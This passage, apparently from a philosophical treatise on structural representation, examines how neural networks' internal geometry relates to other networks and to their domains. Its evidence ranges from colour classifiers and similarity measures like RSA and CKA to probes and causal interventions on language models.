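Agreement between prototypes was higher still, at 0.92 to 0.98 on the same task. Part of this agreement comes from the input spectra. When Townsend averaged the spectra for each category, the distances between these averages correlated with the distances between hidden prototypes at 0.76 to 0.88. As he points out, averaging by category brings information about the task into the comparison, but the correlation also shows that much of the final arrangement was available in the inputs once the chips were sorted by category.

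There is another reason to expect high scores for lightness and saturation. Both are ordered scales, and the distances in two networks can correlate strongly when the order matches, even if the spacing differs. Suppose one network places seven levels of saturation at equal steps along a line, at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Another places them at 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36, so that the last step is 11 times as long as the first. The two sets of distances still correlate at 0.86. A score of 0.98 requires closer agreement, but a good part of it could come from order alone.

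Townsend also compared networks trained on the two sets of chips, using the 627 chips common to both. Agreement between networks that had learned five hues and networks that had learned ten was 0.90, both over all the shared chips and over the five shared prototypes. This partly meets Calvo Garzon's demand for agreement between networks that learned from different examples. But the larger set contained the smaller one, so neither group had to learn red or blue from chips that the other had never encountered.

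### Later measures

Neuroscientists now use a close relative of distance correlation called representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) described it in *Representational Similarity Analysis* as a way to relate measurements of brain activity to behaviour and to computational models. A brain scan records activity in thousands of small volumes of tissue, and no one knows which of them should correspond to which unit in a model. RSA doesn't need this correspondence because, like distance correlation, it correlates two tables of differences between responses, one for each system.

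RSA differs from the earlier method mainly in how it measures distance. Researchers who use RSA often define the difference between two patterns as 1 minus their correlation. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) then have a difference of 0, because the second is the first doubled, although the straight-line distance between them is 3.74. Researchers may also compare only the rank order of the entries in the two tables, and each of these choices changes what counts as the same structure.

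Brown and Farivar argue in *The topology of representational geometry* that typical RSA can't capture the shape of a representational space, because it judges similarity by comparing pairs of dissimilarities. They use tools from computational topology to capture that shape. The rectangle and the tetrahedron described earlier illustrate the concern, since their distances correlate perfectly although only the rectangle is flat.

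Machine-learning researchers often use centred kernel alignment, or CKA, instead. In its simplest form, one first subtracts each unit's average activation. For every pair of items *i* and *j*, one then multiplies their activations unit by unit and adds up the products. This gives a table *K* for the first network and *L* for the second, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where each sum runs over the whole table. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change if one rotates a network's activation space or stretches it equally in all directions. Other ways of scoring the similarity of two items, known as kernels, can replace the sum of products.

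The measures can give very different results for simple shapes. The rectangle and line below are the two four-chip networks from the beginning, and Churchland's formula appears without the rescaling.

| Shapes compared | Distance correlation | Churchland's formula | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shape and a copy twice its size | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rectangle and line | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Hue-order pentagon and mismatched pentagon | −1 | 0.76 | 0 |

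The two pentagons can be anything from exactly opposed to considerably similar, depending on the measure. A structuralist who holds that networks share content to the degree that they share structure therefore has to say which measure captures the relevant structure, and why. A good answer would presumably depend on which relations affect the networks' later processing, and none of these calculations takes that into account.

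### Similar arrangements from different features

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, show that two systems can respond to different features of their inputs and still have nearly the same arrangement. Their first demonstration is mathematical. In one system, the similarity of two responses depends only on the straight-line distance between the inputs. In the other, it depends only on the angle between them, measured from the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are separated by both distance and angle, while (1, 1) and (3, 3) are separated only by distance. If the inputs are chosen so that distance and angle rise together, the two systems have highly correlated arrangements. With other inputs, the correlation is low.

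They then tested real image classifiers on small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network normally. For three others, they changed a single pixel in each photograph, so that the pixel's position gave away the category. For the first of these, they measured how far apart the normal network placed the categories and arranged the pixels to match, so that categories the normal network placed close together also had pixels close together. For the other two, the distances between pixels were unrelated to the normal network's distances in one case and reversed in the other.

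All three networks classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and did little better than chance without it, so they had learned to rely on the pixel. The normal network did equally well with or without the pixel. Yet when the photographs contained the pixel, the network with matching positions agreed with the normal network about as closely as two normal networks agree with each other. The other two agreed with the normal network much less. When the researchers removed the pixel, agreement was low for all three.

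Dujmović and colleagues used a similar method with brain data. They added small patches to photographs that other researchers had shown to macaque monkeys, and chose the patches' positions to match the responses of neurons in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' neurons as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

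Dujmović and colleagues argue that such matches could also arise without researchers arranging them, because natural categories come in hierarchies. Cats are more like dogs than like ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used only shape and another that used only texture could end up with similar arrangements. To test this, they placed the pixels according to such a hierarchy, without copying any system's arrangement. For example, they put the pixels for inanimate things near the top of the picture and those for living things near the bottom. They conclude that misleadingly high scores are plausible with the kinds of image sets researchers routinely use.

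These networks are a problem for strong structuralism. If the arrangement alone fixes content, the pixel network represents what the normal network represents, even though it can't recognise a dog once the pixel is removed. A structuralist could answer that the arrangement also resembles the layout of the pixels, and that the pixel network represents that layout. But the normal network's arrangement resembles the layout just as well, so the normal network would also represent it, which would be odd because that network doesn't use the pixels. Shea's treatment of the tank photographs handles the case more naturally, because performance on new pictures shows which property each network was tracking.

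Dujmović and colleagues also object to calling the arrangement itself a system's representation. They say that most psychologists and neuroscientists use "representation" for a relation between internal states and things in the world.

### Larger networks

The early colour networks had at most a few dozen hidden units, and their close agreement doesn't always carry over to larger networks. Mehrer and colleagues (2020) trained copies of the same image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. The copies were about equally accurate, but their later layers differed substantially. The differences came mainly from how the networks arranged individual images within a category, while the centres of the categories lined up fairly well. Townsend's colour networks show the same pattern, with prototypes agreeing at 0.92 or more and chips within a category at 0.48 to 0.81. In his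 small face networks, however, even the prototypes disagreed.

Huh and colleagues (2024) argued that large networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. On their view, images and texts are like different shadows of the same world, so networks that learn enough from either should arrange their internal states in similar ways. They compared vision models with language models on pictures and their captions, and found that better language models tended to have representations more similar to those of vision models.

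The main measure used by Huh and colleagues compares only close neighbours. For each item, it takes the nearest neighbours in each network and calculates the fraction that appear on both lists. Suppose there are 1,000 items and each list has ten neighbours. If two networks share two of the ten on average, the score is 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is well above chance, but eight of the ten neighbours still differ. Their highest scores between vision and language networks were also far above chance and far below 1, which fits partial convergence better than a nearly complete shared model.

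Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) object that common similarity measures give higher scores to larger networks whether or not those networks have more in common. For example, if two layers each have *n* units with independent random activations, their expected CKA over *m* items is roughly n / (n + m). With 100 items, two random layers of 10 units score about 0.09, and two random layers of 1,000 units score about 0.91. Distance correlation does not have this fault, since the expected correlation between two random lists of distances is about zero.

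To correct for such effects, they compare each score with the scores they get after shuffling the items. They report that most of the apparent convergence in overall arrangement then disappears, but agreement about which items are neighbours remains. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" alternative, in which networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on one overall geometry.

This difference matters for structuralism because, if networks share only neighbourhoods, they could share through structure only the part of content that depends on neighbourhoods. That might be enough to group dogs with wolves, but it would not fix how either compares with ships. For example, bending a straight line of points into a horseshoe can leave each point's nearest neighbours unchanged while bringing the two ends close together. In two networks with these shapes, the same items would be most similar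 to each other, but different items would be furthest apart.

### Matching states without labels

In all these comparisons, the researcher already knows which state in one network goes with which state in the other, usually because the same stimulus produced both. Other experiments find the pairs using only how the states are arranged within each network. These experiments are the best evidence for Churchland's idea that two shapes will usually match in only one way.

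Townsend describes one such experiment on human brains, which Raizada and Connolly published in 2012. Six people each looked at eight categories of things in a scanner. For each person in turn, the researchers removed the labels from the eight patterns of brain activity, leaving only a table of how similar the patterns were to one another. They then tried all 40,320 possible labellings and chose the one that made this table best match the average table for the other five people. This gave the right label for 44 of the 48 patterns, whereas random labelling would get about six right.

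Jha and colleagues (2025) did something similar with models that turn texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings. They trained a system to translate one model's embeddings into another's, using no information about which embeddings came from the same text. They trained it to produce translations that, as a group, resembled the second model's embeddings and that could be translated back into the originals. For many pairs of models, the translated embedding of a text was close to the second model's own embedding of that text.

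Such results answer one of the doubts about structure by showing that real arrangements, unlike a regular pentagon, can be irregular enough to identify individual states. They also show that an arrangement can be evidence about content, since someone with only an unknown model's embeddings could translate them and learn something about the texts.

But they could do so only because they already knew how the second model's embeddings relate to texts. Likewise, the labels in the brain experiment came from the other five people, and the researchers had those labels because they knew what each person was looking at.

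## Experiments that compare a network with its domain

Two networks can match each other perfectly even when both have the hues in the wrong order, so Townsend also compared his colour networks with a description of colour that doesn't come from any network.

### Hue, lightness and saturation

The description comes from the Munsell system, which orders colour chips by how people judge them. Hues form a circle in this system, so Townsend spaced five hues evenly around one, in the order red, yellow, green, blue, purple. He did the same with ten hues for his larger set of chips. Lightness and saturation each form a line, on which the distance between two levels is the difference between their numbers. The chips have eight levels of lightness (2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9) and seven of saturation (1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12).

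For each network, he correlated the distances between category prototypes with the distances in the matching description. The table gives the averages for six groups of networks.

| Chips | Categories | Networks | Hidden units | Accuracy on new chips | Correlation with the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 627 | 5 hues | 120 | 2–25 | 99.4% | 0.89 |
| 627 | 8 lightness levels | 120 | 2–25 | 97.4% | 0.95 |
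| 627 | 7 saturation levels | 105 | 5–25 | 80.9% | 0.94 |
| 1,269 | 10 hues | 105 | 5–25 | 96.9% | 0.97 |
| 1,269 | 8 lightness levels | 105 | 5–25 | 99.8% | 0.97 |
| 1,269 | 7 saturation levels | 105 | 5–25 | 87.4% | 0.97 |

The training labels did not specify these relations. Each category had its own output unit, and classifying red as purple was just as wrong as classifying it as green. The saturation networks made the most errors but still matched their description closely. This could happen if they mostly confused neighbouring levels, since the averages would then stay in order.

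The results help answer whether training ever produces a badly mismatched network, which the pentagon example left open. The average correlation was 0.89, so at most six of the 120 five-hue networks could have the arrangement that correlates with the hue circle at −1, and there could be six only if all the others matched the circle perfectly.

Five hues are nevertheless a weak test. They have only 12 distinguishable arrangements on a regular pentagon, so a random one has a 1 in 12 chance of matching perfectly. The matches in the 120 networks may not be independent, because all the networks learned from the same chips. If something about those spectra pushes every network towards the same order, the 120 results are closer to a single draw than to 120 separate ones.

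The ten-hue result is much stronger. Ten hues have 181,440 distinguishable arrangements on a regular ring, and swapping two neighbours on a perfect ring lowers the correlation to about 0.90, so an average of 0.97 is very unlikely to be an accident. But the prototypes may not form a neat ring, because Pearson's *r* doesn't change when a constant is added to all the distances. The ten prototypes could be almost equally far apart, with small differences that follow the order of the hues.

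Luck is also unlikely to explain the order of the lightness and saturation levels, since seven levels can be arranged in 2,520 ways even if a reversed order counts as the same. But the order of the lightness levels is easy to explain, because a lighter chip generally reflects more light across the spectrum, and Townsend suggests that lightness is tied directly to the overall strength of the input.

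Townsend also gave every chip a position in the three-dimensional Munsell colour space, which combines hue, lightness and saturation. Distances between individual chips in the lightness networks correlated with distances in this space at only about 0.16. This is because a lightness network should group a vivid red with an equally light green, although the two are far apart in the colour space. The same networks therefore match colour very well or hardly at all, depending on whether colour is described by lightness alone or by all three dimensions. Townsend had a good reason to prefer the lightness scale, since he had trained the networks to classify lightness. But that reason comes from the networks' task, so the task, rather than the degree of resemblance, determined the domain.

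### How much of the match comes from the spectra?

The distances between average spectra correlated with the distances between hidden prototypes at 0.76 to 0.88, so much of the networks' match with colour may have come from their inputs. Estimating how much requires knowing how well the average spectra match the hue circle. Townsend doesn't report this, but his other figures set limits on it.

The earlier formula for three lists of distances applies here too. For ten hues, the hidden prototypes correlate with the average spectra at 0.81 and with the hue circle at 0.97. The correlation between the spectra and the hue circle must then be at least

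0.81 × 0.97 − √((1 − 0.81²)(1 − 0.97²)) ≈ 0.64

Adding the square root instead of subtracting it gives the maximum, about 0.93. The figures are averages over many networks, but these limits still apply because the spectra and the hue circle are the same for all of them. For five hues, the limits are much wider, from 0.38 to 0.97.

So the average spectra of the ten hues already have a good part of the ring structure. The ring closes because purple surfaces typically reflect light from both ends of the visible spectrum, so their spectra partly resemble those of both red and blue surfaces.

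Inheritance in this simple form can't explain the whole match, however. A partial correlation measures how far two lists agree once one has removed from each whatever a third list predicts. If *a* is the correlation between the hidden prototypes and the spectra, *b* that between the hidden prototypes and the hue circle, and *c* that between the spectra and the hue circle, the partial correlation between the hidden prototypes and the hue circle is

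(b − ac) / √((1 − a²)(1 − c²))

We don't know *c*, but for a network with Townsend's average scores, the result is at least 0.91 for ten hues and at least 0.71 for five, whatever *c* is. The hidden prototypes therefore match hue in ways that the distances between average spectra don't predict.

The extra match could still come from the spectra. Vivid yellow chips are much lighter than vivid blue ones, so their average spectra are further apart than a difference in hue alone would make them. A network that sorts chips by hue has to discount lightness, which could make the ring more even without adding anything specific to human judgement. Townsend doesn't report two controls that would help to test this. One is to compare the spectra with the hue circle after scaling them all to the same overall brightness. The other is to repeat the comparison with untrained networks, because even random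 weights pass on some of the structure of their inputs.

### Surfaces or human judgements?

The Munsell system describes how colours look to people, whereas the networks received measurements of light reflected from surfaces. The human eye has three kinds of colour receptor, so two surfaces with different reflectance spectra can look exactly alike under a given light. Such surfaces count as different if the domain is reflectance, but as the same if it is human colour perception.

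In *Correspondence and Construction*, Dupre discusses colour vision as one of two main examples of mental representations that don't seem to correspond to any feature of the perceiver's surroundings. If colour vision has no such counterpart, a network could match the Munsell system perfectly without resembling the surfaces whose spectra it received. A structuralist might then say that the network represents colours as people see them. But its only link to human vision is the category labels, which don't specify which hues look alike.

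It is hard to tell which domain a network matches using ordinary colour chips, because surfaces with similar spectra usually also look similar. Pairs of surfaces that look alike but have different spectra would be more informative. If the network's representations of the two surfaces were nearly the same, that would be evidence that the domain is human perception. If they were far apart, that would be evidence that it is reflectance.

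*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) uses partial correlation to measure how well vision models agree with human colour categories beyond what distances in a colour space predict. It also describes a study by Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, who compared sixteen networks with people's judgements of colour similarity. They used both the usual method, which pairs the colours in advance, and one that searches for the best pairing using only the two sets of similarities. The second method is directly relevant to whether structure can determine which state goes with which colour.

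Townsend had no comparable description for faces. A researcher could ask people to rate how alike the faces look, measure the shapes of the heads, or compare the photographs pixel by pixel, and each method might give a different correlation with the same network. Without a choice among them, it's unclear what domain the shared arrangement of his larger face networks could reflect.

### Weights that look like spectra

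O'Brien and Opie also claim a resemblance between a network and its domain, namely that incoming weights have the shapes of average colour spectra. Townsend tested whether this holds beyond their three-colour example, using networks that sort five hues.

He first looked at two networks with five hidden units, so that each hue could in principle have its own unit. Some sets of incoming weights resembled an average spectrum to varying degrees, but others did not. He found no clear resemblance in networks with two, three, four and 25 hidden units, and some of their weights had erratic shapes that were hard to relate to any aspect of the task.

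A network with erratic weights can still perform well because reflectance spectra are smooth. Suppose a chip reflects 0.40 of the light at one wavelength and 0.41 at the next. Adding 5 to the first weight and subtracting 5 from the second makes a plot of the weights look very different, but changes the hidden unit's input by only 0.05. Training does little to remove such spikes because they barely affect performance, so a plot of the weights is a poor guide to what they do.

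Townsend suggests that the average spectra may be spread across several sets of weights in complicated combinations. That may be true, but a partial match between the spectra and combinations of weights would not be enough to show it, because random weights would also match partly. Each spectrum is a list of 61 numbers, and suitable combinations of 25 random lists of that length would capture on average about 41 per cent of any spectrum's squared length. Trained weights would have to do much better than this. One could instead measure how strongly each set of weights responds to each average spectrum, but those responses determine the hidden activations, so this would mostly repeat the comparison with activation patterns.

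### Colour words in language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether three language models trained only on text, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, arrange colour words in a way that matches how people perceive colours. These models receive no measurements of light, so they can't learn the arrangement of colours from them.

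They used data from 51 people who had each named the 330 chips of a Munsell chart, and kept the 18 most common colour terms. To describe the domain, they took the chips that people had given each name and averaged their positions in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that distances correspond to perceived differences. To get the models' internal states, they put each term into the same 366 simple sentences, such as one saying that a skirt is red, and averaged the resulting states. Using the same sentences meant that differences between the terms couldn't come from context.

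They first compared similarities directly, by measuring how closely the model and the colour space agreed when ranking the 153 pairs of the 18 terms by similarity. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of comparisons where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. Without ties, a τ of 0.24 means that the rankings agree in 62 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent by chance. For normally distributed data, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.37, far below what Townsend found in networks that received spectra.

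The match is weak but probably real, since the correlations were no longer significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the positions of the colours. Much of the match comes from broad groups of similar colours. For example, the nearest neighbours of "violet" include "purple", "lavender", "pink" and "orange" in both BERT and the colour space, but the order within such groups isn't always the same. Larger versions of BERT tended to match better, but fastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, scored 0.23, almost as high as BERT.

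A second test gave much higher scores. The researchers fitted a linear map from the models' states to the three CIELAB coordinates and tested it on chips left out of the fitting. The score was the share of variation the map explained, minus the share such a map explained when they randomly shuffled the chips' colours. It reached 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA with the same set of sentences.

### What a trained probe can supply

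The linear map in the second test is a probe, a small model that an experimenter trains to predict some property from a network's internal states. A successful probe shows that someone can extract the property from those states. It is weaker evidence of structural resemblance than a direct comparison of distances, because the structure may come from the probe rather than the network.

Suppose a language model has a separate direction for each of three cities, with Paris at (1, 0, 0), Madrid at (0, 1, 0) and Tokyo at (0, 0, 1). In the model, every pair of cities is 1.41 apart, although Paris is really far closer to Madrid than to Tokyo. But a probe with the weights 48.9, 40.4 and 35.7 gives the correct latitude for all three, and another set of weights gives the longitudes. The map is then in the probe's weights, which came from the coordinates that the experimenter used to train it.

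Testing a probe on new items doesn't always remove this problem. In the colour study, for example, the chips had no states of their own in the language model, so the researchers gave each chip a weighted average of the states for the terms people had used to name it. A chip that half the people called red and half called orange would get the midpoint between the states for those two terms. If a probe maps the state for "red" to an average red and the state for "orange" to an average orange, it will map that midpoint to a colour between them, whatever the two states are.

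With only 18 terms and about a thousand dimensions, almost any 18 different vectors would allow such a map, so random vectors would probably score well too. The researchers' control doesn't rule this out, because swapping the chips' colours also breaks the connection between a chip's colour and its names. The simple word-count methods in the study scored 0.70 to 0.72, not far below BERT, as we would expect if much of the score came from the human naming data. A better control would keep the naming data and replace the models' states with random vectors.

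Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, recognised this kind of problem in their own experiments. They gave Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of tens of thousands of places, people, works and headlines, and trained linear probes to predict locations or dates from the models' internal states. They used existing models and trained only the probes, although Williams says they trained the language models on a special dataset of places and events.

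The table gives results for the largest model. R² is the share of the variation in locations or dates that the probe predicts for names not used in its training, so 1 would be perfect. For each name, the researchers found the share of other names whose predictions were closer to its true location or date than its own prediction was. The error is the average of these shares, and chance would give 0.5. The last column shows the error when the researchers left a whole country, state, borough, century, decade or year out of the probe's training.

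| What the probe predicted | Names | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.91 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.86 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures' year of death | 37,539 | 0.84 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
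| Dates of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last column matters most for resemblance. A model might record only which country a place is in, and a probe could then learn where each country is and put every place at its country's centre. Such a probe should fail on a country left out of its training data. The actual probes did worse on left-out countries but stayed well above chance. They tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right absolute position.

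Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has a spatial arrangement. They point out that it could instead have a hierarchy of yes-or-no features. If one feature marks places in Europe, a probe trained without French cities can still put them somewhere in Europe. The evidence for time is better, because leaving out a century hardly increased the error. The evidence for a detailed map of New York is poor, since the probes did little better than chance on a borough left out of their training.

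They also restricted the probes to the directions along which the models' states vary most. A few directions weren't enough, but as they added more, the predicted order of places and dates improved much faster than the predictions of exact coordinates and dates. They took this as further evidence that the models represent space and time, within roughly the top dozen directions. This restriction makes it harder for a probe to build a map out of obscure details, so the test comes closer to a direct comparison.

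A direct comparison can miss a resemblance that is there. Suppose two directions in a model's activation space form an accurate map, in which no two places are more than 1 unit apart, but a third direction separates cities from lakes by 10 units. A city is then closer to every other city than to the lake beside it. The overall distances mostly reflect the difference between cities and lakes, but a probe that ignores the third direction still finds the map. Something like this happens in Llama-2, where several of the directions of greatest variation separate different types of entity. So even when the score is low, as BERT's is for colour words, some part of the model may resemble the domain more closely than the whole does.

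### Measuring the arrangement without a probe

Some later work on places does not rely on probes alone. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) takes places three at a time and directly compares the distances and angles between a language model's internal states with those on a map. It reports consistently high correlations for both. A match in one triangle is weak evidence because it involves only three distances, but a match across many triangles is good evidence of a shared layout.

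*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) instead sorts a model's internal states for a grid of locations into clusters, without using the coordinates, and colours a map of London or Los Angeles by cluster. If neighbouring locations end up in the same cluster, the clustering procedure can't have learned this from the map. Some of the patterns were too coarse to divide the cities into coherent regions. Even a clear pattern would need a further check if the prompts gave the locations as coordinates, because nearby locations would have similar prompts. The order in the model's states could then come from its input, as may have happened with the colour networks.

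Relations such as one object being inside another raise the same concern. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes recover such relations almost perfectly, which is unsurprising if the text states them outright. The paper's other analysis is more relevant to resemblance. It reduces the models' states to fewer dimensions and finds a subspace that captures the structure of the relations. The researchers interpret this subspace as roughly equivalent to three-dimensional space.

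The shape of such an arrangement may also differ from the domain's in ways that barely lower the correlation. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that historical time forms curved lines in language models and that geographic maps form curved sheets. If seven equally spaced dates lie along a half circle, the straight-line distances between them still correlate at 0.98 with the true intervals, although the first and last dates are much closer together than they would be on a straight line. A structuralist would have to say whether the model misrepresents long intervals as too short or whether the relevant distances run along the curve.

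None of these comparisons shows whether the model uses the arrangement. A map inside a language model may go unused, like the distances between hues in Townsend's classifiers. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Linear probes could partly recover spatial information from the middle layers of language models, with R² values peaking at 0.37 to 0.40. But the information differed between kinds of spatial task, and the researchers concluded that it was only weakly integrated into the models' decisions.

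## Experiments that alter a network's internal structure

A network can contain an accurate arrangement of a domain and be unable to use it. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that the small language model GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in calendar order around a circle. But when they asked it 49 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, it got 8 right, about as many as it would get by guessing a day at random.

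In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish between information that a state carries, information that is useful for the system's goals, information in a format that later processes could use, and information that the system actually uses. A rat looking for food in a maze might have brain states that carry easily decoded information about wall texture, which doesn't help it find food. Even information that is both useful and easy to decode can go unused. Comparing a state's structure with the structure of what it represents therefore doesn't show whether the system uses the state. To find that out, an experimenter has to change the state and see what the system does.

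### Testing sensitivity and success

Williams's two conditions for exploitation, causal sensitivity and relevance to success, each suggest an experiment. To test sensitivity, researchers can change the relations among a network's internal states and check whether later processing changes. To test relevance to success, they can make the states match the domain better or worse and check whether performance improves or declines.

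A test of sensitivity requires only access to the network, while a test of success also requires a description of the domain and a standard for good answers. Suppose a network picks which of ten color chips looks most like a sample by comparing distances between activation points. If moving the points changes its choices, the network is sensitive to those distances. But whether the new choices are worse depends on whether the right answer is the chip closest to the sample in hue or in lightness.

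A network can also be sensitive to one relation but not to others. It might respond to the offset between two points (the distance and direction from one to the other) but not to whether one region of activation space lies inside another. Williams therefore thinks researchers have to test each proposed relation separately.

### Turning a country into its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, changed the internal states of GPT2-Medium, a larger version of GPT-2. The model builds up a running state for the next word, and each layer adds vectors to it. One of these vectors comes from the layer's feedforward part, which works much like the hidden layer of a colour classifier. The experiment went as follows:

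1. They gave the model an example, that the capital of France is Paris, and asked for the capital of Poland.
2. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the running state, to see which word it would produce at that point. At layer 18 the word was "Poland", and after the feedforward part of layer 19 it was "Warsaw".
3. They saved the vector that this feedforward part had added.
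4. They gave the model a meaningless repeating text, "table mug free China", cut off just before "China" was due again. Nothing in the text suggested capitals.
5. They replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, and the model's top word became "Beijing".

They did the same with vectors for putting a word in capital letters and for changing a verb into the past tense.

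| Task | Correct word came out on top | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Word to capital letters | 53.5% | 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In many of the remaining cases, the right word moved up the model's ranking without reaching the top. For countries, the capital's average rank improved from about tenth to third. Sometimes the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the intervention failed so often on capitals because the model had only weak associations for rarely mentioned countries. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect was strong for capital letters but weaker for the other two tasks.

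The method worked only for one-to-one relations, where each item has a single partner. This makes sense geometrically, because adding the same vector to two different points always gives two different points. For example, no single vector can take both Paris and Lyon to exactly the same point for France.

A vector taken from Poland often works for China, so the offset from a country to its capital must be roughly the same for many countries, at least in the directions that affect the output. But the experiment moved one activation without changing any of these offsets or the arrangement of the other activations. Such a move can change the output even if the arrangement doesn't matter. If later layers stored one word for each region of activation space, moving a state from the "China" region to the "Beijing" region would change the word, wherever those regions were.

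As a speculative extension of the findings, Williams describes a mechanism that would be sensitive to relations. The model would compute the offset between its states for France and Paris, then apply it to Poland. Alternatively, the model might detect a question about capitals and add a vector stored in its weights. One could test which it does by slightly shifting the state for "Paris" in the example. The state for the model's answer should shift by the same amount if the model computes the offset, but should change little if it uses a stored vector.

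The relevant offsets may also exist only in part of the activation space. A model's state for a word encodes its spelling as well as its meaning, and *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that arithmetic with these offsets works only in the part that encodes meaning. If so, it would be a mistake to test sensitivity to distances in the whole space.

### Moving cities on an internal map

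An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes closer to testing whether internal structure matters to a network's success. As Williams reports, they trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from the internal states of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt named a city, they pushed the model's state towards or away from the one that the probe associated with the city's true coordinates, then tested whether the model could name the city's country. Pushing the state away made the answers much worse, while pushing it closer made them slightly better. The researchers suggested that the improvement was small because the models were already near their best.

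So accuracy depended on the match, as we would expect if the models used a map. But a large push can also reduce accuracy by producing a state that never occurs in normal use, so a useful control would be to apply equally large pushes in unrelated directions. The question about countries is also a weak test, because a model could store each country as a separate region, without arranging the regions geographically, and still answer wrongly when someone pushed Tokyo out of the region for Japan. Asking which of two cities is nearer to Tokyo would better test whether the model uses distances.

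### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues also studied two models that can do calendar arithmetic. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 questions about weekdays and 125 of the 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. In both models, the states for weekdays form a circle, and so do the states for months.

To test whether the models use the circles, they trained a probe to find the circle within the five directions in which the states varied most. They then replaced one day's position on the circle with another's. A model may carry the same information elsewhere in its state, so they set everything outside the circle to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this intervention changed the models' preferred answers almost as much as replacing the layer's entire state.

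Next they tried positions that no weekday occupies, inside and outside the circle in one layer of Mistral. The model's answer depended mainly on the angle around the circle, as it should if the angle indicates the day.

With five directions to work with and only seven days to place, the probe could arrange almost any seven points roughly into a circle. But the circles are also visible without the probe, in the two directions of greatest variation. The researchers had also found a plane containing the weekday circle in layer 8 of Mistral, by grouping directions that a separate program had learned without any information about the calendar. Changing positions in that plane was nearly as effective as using the probe's circle, and it still worked two layers earlier, where the probe trained on layer 8 had no effect. The circle therefore seems to be part of the model rather than a product of the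 probe.

These experiments still move one state among fixed positions. They show that later processing uses the position on the circle to identify which day the prompt mentioned. A model could then look up the answer in a stored list, in which case it wouldn't matter that Monday lies next to Tuesday. The circular order would matter only if the model did its arithmetic by moving around the circle.

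### Different ways to add on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 8 + 10 = 6 on a 12-hour dial. Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that small networks trained only on this task don't all use the same method. Engels and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the networks have circular representations of the two numbers and compute the answer from them with either a "clock" algorithm or a separate "pizza" algorithm.

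Suppose each number on a 12-hour dial has a point on a circle of radius 1, with 0 at (1, 0) and each successive number 30 degrees further around. The clock method adds two numbers by adding their angles, which gives the point for the sum, so every pair that adds up to 6 leads to (−1, 0). Calculating that point from the coordinates of the original two requires multiplication, because cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

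The pizza method averages the two points instead. The averages for pairs that add up to 6 all lie on one line through the centre, and each of the other sums has its own line, so the lines cut the circle into slices.

| Numbers | Sum | Clock method | Pizza method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.87) |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, 0) |
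| 8 and 10 | 6 | (−1, 0) | (0, −0.87) |

The average for 0 and 6 is at the centre, which lies on every line, so it doesn't identify the sum. A network that uses this method needs more circles with different spacing to handle such pairs.

Two networks could therefore have the same circle for their inputs and give the same correct answers, but have quite different states in between. The clock network's intermediate state depends only on the sum, while the pizza network's also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For example, the pairs 2 and 4, and 8 and 10, produce the same point in the clock network but points 1.73 apart in the pizza network.

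Two networks that perform the same task may not have states with the same content at every stage. On a theory that ties content to inputs and outputs, both networks represent the two numbers and give the same answer, but we still need to examine each network to determine what the states in between represent. A structuralist who compares only the input circles has a worse problem, because those circles are identical in both networks.

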